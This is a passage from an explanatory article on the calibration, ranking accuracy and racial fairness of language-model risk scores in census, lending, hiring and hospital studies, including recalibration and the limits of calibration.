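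The ranking results fit this interpretation less well. If the stated number were just a better report of the same underlying estimate, it should rank people at least as well as the letters do, apart from the effect of ties. On moving house, however, GPT-4o mini's AUC is 0.57 with letters and 0.49 with stated numbers. On employment, the stated numbers rank people better for every tuned model. Each method appears to capture information that the other misses on some tasks, so both are unlikely to come from a single stored estimate.

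The experiment can't settle what the model believes, because the two prompts differ in their wording, in the answers they allow and in how the software computes the score. A test of belief would also have to check whether the number predicts the model's other behavior, such as which bets it would accept. In practice, a user can treat the two numbers as different risk scores from the same model and check either against real outcomes.

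### Reasoning models and hidden token probabilities

Some online model providers do not reveal token probabilities, and the folktexts README warns that the package cannot use their models in the normal way. This affects both methods, because the software also needs token probabilities to pick the digits of a stated number.

A newer option avoids the problem by having the model reason in writing and end with a line such as "Probability: 80%", from which the software extracts the number. This also suits reasoning models, which are trained to work through a question before answering. The README describes the feature as experimental and directs users to a separate branch of the code, although the socialfoundations documentation already lists it among the package's settings.

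Written reasoning can make token-probability scores almost useless. When Jang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason about the intensive care patients before answering yes or no, the model put at least 99.98% of its probability on one answer for every patient. The reasoning often ended with a conclusion such as "this patient is likely to die", which made the next word almost certain.

An alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that predict the outcome as the risk score. Jang and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b on predicting which patients would die. Repeated sampling identified those patients better than a single stated probability did, but only with about 30 answers per patient instead of one. They compared how well the two methods ranked patients, so the result does not establish which is better calibrated.

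Newer models' stated probabilities were still unreliable in the hospital study. GPT-5.1, released by OpenAI in late 2025, had an ECE of 0.085 when predicting deaths in hospital and 0.161 when predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its Brier score for deaths was 0.103, better than the 0.12 from giving every patient the base rate of 14%. For sepsis, which only 4% of patients developed, its Brier score was 0.084, about twice the 0.04 from using the base rate. Most of the sepsis error must come from scores that were too high, because with so few cases there is little room to underestimate the risk.

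In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know the kind of population facts that good risk scores depend on. They asked models to state a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes. The estimates were roughly as informative as five random records from the relevant group. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gave better distributions than GPT-4o in all three subject areas, but a model's uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy only in the health data. Changing the amount of reasoning made no important difference.

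*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports better results on a rather different task, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. However, the models had detailed information about the benchmarks, and they were estimating rates rather than outcomes for individual people.

The most recent broad test with folktexts, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), used token probabilities from older models on 31 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and transport. GPT-4o mini's median ECE was 0.24, the same as its ECE on ACSIncome, so its token probabilities are poorly calibrated outside census data too. Models' advance ratings of their own skill at a task were a relatively poor guide to how well they would rank people. No folktexts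 results appear to have been published for models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether current models state better probabilities on the census tasks.

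## What the findings mean for decisions about people

Lenders, employers and hospitals often act on a risk score by comparing it with a threshold, so errors in the scores can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a lender gains $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $4,000 when one defaults. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8, so it approves everyone with a higher score. In the earlier two-group example, 100 people have a score of 0.9, but only 70 of them have the outcome. If the outcome is repayment, the lender approves all 100 and expects 90 to repay, for a profit of $50,000. Only 70 repay, so it loses $50,000. A calibrated model would have given these people a score of 0.7, and the lender would have turned them all down.

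Calibration matters less when the number of places is fixed. A clinic that can treat 50 patients can take the 50 with the highest scores, which requires only that the scores rank patients well.

A language model's scores can overstate risk enough to make a decision threshold unreliable, as one hospital study shows. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) 18 clinical facts about each of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. Of these patients, 86 died in hospital. With the simplest prompt, the published error rates imply that about 237 patients had scores above 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, at least half of those patients would be expected to die, but only 83 (35%) did.

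Kuo and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms. It was between 0.74 and 0.88 for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt, but 0.16 for an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals. A threshold chosen for one model or prompt may therefore work badly with another.

### Recalibration and the need for known outcomes

Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency of the outcome among people who received similar scores. In the two-group example, it changes 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.3. When there are many different scores, a common method is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that maps scores to outcome frequencies and never falls as the score rises. This keeps people in the same order, except that it creates ties where the curve is flat.

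The improvement from recalibration can be large. In *Toward practical screening of mortality risk*, isotonic regression cut the Brier score of an XGBoost mortality model from 0.097 to 0.055. The model's original risk scores were too high overall, even though it was trained on known outcomes.

A model trained on known outcomes isn't necessarily well calibrated, and it can have a worse Brier score than a language model. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* reports a Brier score of 0.174 for logistic regression, compared with 0.167 for a Gemini model and 0.157 for a GPT model. XGBoost had the best score, 0.129.

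Recalibration requires data on people whose outcomes are already known. About 1,000 people are enough for a rough correction, because with 100 in each of ten score bins, the standard error of the outcome rate in each bin is at most five percentage points. By comparison, the conventional models in the census study were trained on 1.5 million records.

But the main attraction of a language model was that it needed no past cases, and Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that their results call this advantage into question. A lender with 1,000 past loans could also use them to train a conventional model, so the fair comparison is between that model and the recalibrated language model. The past cases also need to resemble future ones, because a correction fitted to one population may not suit another.

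### Scores for different racial groups

A single recalibration curve gives the same correction to everyone with the same score, so it can't remove differences between groups. A score can be calibrated for the whole population but too high for one group and too low for another. Calibration within groups is a stricter condition:

P(*Y* = 1 | *G* = *g*, *f(X)* = *r*) = *r*

for every group *g* and every score *r* that the model gives. Researchers have used versions of this condition as a test of fairness since the 1960s.

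Cruz and colleagues compared scores for White, Black and Asian people, the three largest racial categories in ACSIncome. The tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black individuals an average of 0.17 lower than Asian individuals with the same true chance of a high income. For the tuned Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13. If a lender approved applicants with scores above 0.6, an Asian applicant with a score of 0.65 would be approved, but a Black applicant who was just as likely to have a high income and had a score of 0.48 would be rejected.

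These were the two worst cases. Cruz and colleagues found a weaker form of the same tendency in other tuned models. With GPT-4o mini, the differences between groups shrank when the model output a probability as a number.

The paper also measures whether scores are too high or too low for each group overall, using the signed calibration error (SCE):

SCE = (1/*n*) × Σ (*rᵢ* − *yᵢ*), summed over the *n* people in the group

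Here *rᵢ* is a person's score and *yᵢ* is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise. The SCE is the group's average score minus the share of the group with the outcome. A positive value means the scores are too high on average. An SCE of 0 does not imply calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the two-group example, the average score is 0.55 and the outcome rate is 0.50, so the SCE is 0.05, although the ECE is 0.15.

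By this measure, base models favoured Black individuals over White and Asian individuals, and tuned models did the reverse. The only exceptions were the two tuned Gemma models, which gave nearly everyone a high score. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this difference arises partly because base models' scores are too close together and tuned models' scores are too extreme.

Suppose some people have an 80% chance of a high income and everyone else has a 20% chance. The people with the higher chance make up 70% of group A and 30% of group B. One model gives them a score of 0.55 and everyone else 0.45, while another gives them 0.95 and everyone else 0.05. Neither model uses group membership.

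| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high income | 62% | 38% |
| Average score, first model | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| SCE, first model | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Average score, second model | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| SCE, second model | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The first model favours group B because it pulls everyone's score towards the middle, which raises the scores of people unlikely to have a high income. The second favours group A because it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of people. In the census data, high earners are disproportionately Asian and low earners disproportionately Black, so the same mechanism can produce racial differences even if a model doesn't use race.

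But this mechanism can't explain the gap of 0.17. In the example, people with the same chance of a high income get the same score whatever their group, so Mixtral's scores must also have depended on something else that differed between the groups. That could be race itself, or a feature linked to race, such as occupation or place of birth, that the model weighted wrongly.

Race had the lowest average importance of the ten features, and Cruz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not explicitly use it. The shuffling test described earlier does not establish this, because it measures only the fall in AUC across the whole population, and a model could lower a minority group's scores with little effect on the overall AUC.

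Whether a low score harms someone also depends on what it predicts. A low score for income is a disadvantage to a loan applicant, but a low score for reoffending is an advantage to a defendant. Cruz and colleagues stress that their analysis is far from exhaustive and warn against using such scores in consequential decisions without a full fairness audit.

### Results on 316 tasks

Ren and colleagues used folktexts to test whether these problems extend beyond the census. They started with one prediction task from each of 31 datasets, including the five census tasks. They then hid other columns in turn and had the models predict those, which brought the total to 316 tasks. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

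Calibration was also poor on the 31 original tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B had a median ECE of 0.17, compared with the 0.24 mentioned earlier for GPT-4o mini. But Ren and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the 2024 study's account of over-confidence. On many tasks the scores were too high for almost everyone or too low for almost everyone, whereas an over-confident model gives scores that are too high at the top of the range and too low at the bottom.

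A model whose scores are uniformly too high can be either over-confident or under-confident, so these descriptions don't contradict each other. Suppose 10% of people have an outcome and a model gives everyone a score of 0.95. Its scores are too high, and it is badly over-confident because it predicts "yes" for everyone with a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 10% of the time. The tuned Gemma models had this problem on ACSIncome. If the model gave everyone 0.3 instead, its scores would still be too high, but it would be under-confident because it would predict "no" with a confidence of 0.7 and be right 90% of the time.

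The newer results show that over-confidence does not fully describe the errors, even in tuned models. The type of error determines what recalibration requires. If scores are uniformly too high, someone who knows only the base rate can remove much of the error by lowering them all. Correcting over-confidence means moving scores away from both extremes, and labelled cases are needed to determine how far.

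Ranking quality also varied widely across tasks. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 on the 31 original tasks, but its AUC was above 0.9 on some and near or below 0.5 on others. Differences between tasks within the same dataset accounted for 81% of the variation in its AUC, and differences between datasets accounted for only 19%. A bank that finds a model predicts one fact about its customers well therefore can't assume it will predict another well.

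Some columns are harder to predict than others. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided GPT-4o mini's AUC by that of an XGBoost model trained on the same task, and the share of variation that was between datasets rose to 53%. This suggests that the model predicts better on some subjects than others, even allowing for difficulty, but a user who needs accurate predictions still has to test it on the particular task.

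The scores can be useful even when they are poorly calibrated. Predictions with scores near 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, so an organisation could act on those predictions and pass the uncertain cases to a person. Ren and colleagues measured how well the extremeness of a score separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUC ranged from about 0.4, slightly worse than chance, to almost 0.9, and was highest on tasks where the model ranked people well.

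Measuring how much a model's scores vary from person to person requires no labelled cases, and tasks with more variation tended to have a higher AUC. For GPT-4o mini, the average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation of the scores was at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall. There were clear exceptions, and Ren and colleagues recommend this check only for choosing which tasks to investigate further. They still advise testing on labelled data for consequential uses.

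### Comparisons with locally trained models in hospitals

Hospitals are a demanding test for language models because many already have the records needed to train a conventional model. In the study of patients with bleeding in the brain, XGBoost, a conventional model, had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.87 for ChatGPT. Showing ChatGPT examples of patients who had died, or having it reason step by step, did not improve how well it ranked patients by risk.

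The gap was much wider for older models. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees on records from two medical centres. They drew 1,500 cases from each centre and asked the language models for a prediction and how likely it was to be correct. GPT-4's AUC was 0.63 for predicting discharge within 24 hours and 0.60 for transfer to intensive care, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for the trees.

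Brown and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was the fairest of the models by their measures, which compare error rates and positive predictions between groups. This is weak evidence in GPT-4's favour, because a model that barely distinguishes between patients will often treat groups alike.

With newer models, the result depends more on the hospital and the data. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) predicted which emergency patients would return and be admitted within nine days of being sent home. The language models summarised each patient's notes and records, then made a prediction. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a few worked examples did slightly better than the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, GPT-5 mini did about as well as a simple logistic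 regression. The Vanderbilt sample included only 106 patients who returned, too few to detect a small difference.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, found that language models are most competitive when training data is scarce. In predicting deaths from structured hospital records, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.86 with examples in its prompt. The best conventional model had 0.80 when trained on very few cases and 0.94 when trained on the full dataset. The language models were stronger on doctors' notes. Given only notes from the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.91 without training on the task, compared with 0.88 for a specialised medical text model.

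| Study | Outcome | Language model's AUC | Locally trained model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.86–0.87 | 0.91 |
| Brown and colleagues | Discharge within 24 hours | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Brown and colleagues | Transfer to intensive care | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Liu and colleagues, New York | Return and admission | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Liu and colleagues, Tennessee | Return and admission | 0.79 | 0.80 |
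| Zhu and colleagues, structured records | Death in hospital | 0.86 | 0.94 |

These AUCs do not measure calibration, and neither Kuo and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues formally tested it. Brown and colleagues did test it, and GPT-4's Brier score for transfers to intensive care was 0.219, compared with 0.042 for the trees. A hospital therefore has less evidence to go on if it needs probabilities rather than a ranking of patients by risk.

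### When many organisations use similar models

If most lenders used the same model, a person it scored too low could be turned down by all of them. Researchers call this a monoculture. The opposite worry, multiplicity, is that equally accurate models disagree so much that the decision about a person depends on which model an organisation chooses.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, looked for both problems in 50 language models, using six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. They found that the models' predictions were similar, but that people were rarely shut out systematically with no recourse. Changing the prompt also caused some variation in a single model's predictions.

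*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that a finding of excess agreement between models depends on how often the researcher assumes independent models would agree, and on which models and cases the researcher includes. Some agreement is desirable on the census tasks, because two models that both gave everyone the best possible score would agree completely.

A group can also be at a disadvantage without being shut out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real job applications screened by algorithms from pymetrics, a hiring technology company. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to models with an adverse impact on Black applicants, which means the models favoured them at a markedly lower rate. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position that used such a model.

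### What calibration cannot establish

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it can't show whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. A lender cares about repayment, and even a perfectly calibrated score for earning above $50,000 is only an indirect guide to that. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their medical needs. Its scores appeared well calibrated by race as predictions of cost, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score because spending did not reflect need equally in the two groups.

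Past decisions can also shape the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child welfare agency received reports about 100 similar families and helped 80 of them. With help, 20% of such families are reported again, and without it, 60% are. So 16 of the 80 families that got help and 12 of the other 20 were reported again, a total of 28. A model that gives all 100 families a score of 0.28 is perfectly calibrated. But if the agency uses that score to decide which families can safely go without help, it will underestimate their risk, which is 60% without help.

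The model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under past decisions for families with recorded features *X*. The agency needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is the outcome a family would have without help. One solution is to train only on families that received no help. This works if the recorded features include everything that affected both the agency's past choices and the outcome, and if some families of every kind went without help.

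Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for this problem when they write code for a predictive model. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six models in their first set did so in the child welfare and healthcare scenarios. Five newer models did so in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of child welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99–100% of responses used a suitable procedure.

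The same problem arises when a language model produces the risk score. A user could ask the model how likely another report is if the family gets no help. But for families that did get help, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so checking the model's answer requires the same assumptions.

Even an accurate estimate of the right quantity is not enough to decide what to do. An agency that knows a family has a 60% risk of another report still does not know whether an investigation would help or harm the family. Zhang and Coston treat a valid prediction as an early requirement for using a model in such settings, and say the decision must also account for concerns such as surveillance and institutional power.

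Cruz and colleagues present folktexts as a way to detect one potential problem, a language model's failure to represent outcome uncertainty. They say that their measures are not sufficient grounds for using a model in consequential decisions, and that good calibration gives little indication of how a model's scores would affect people.
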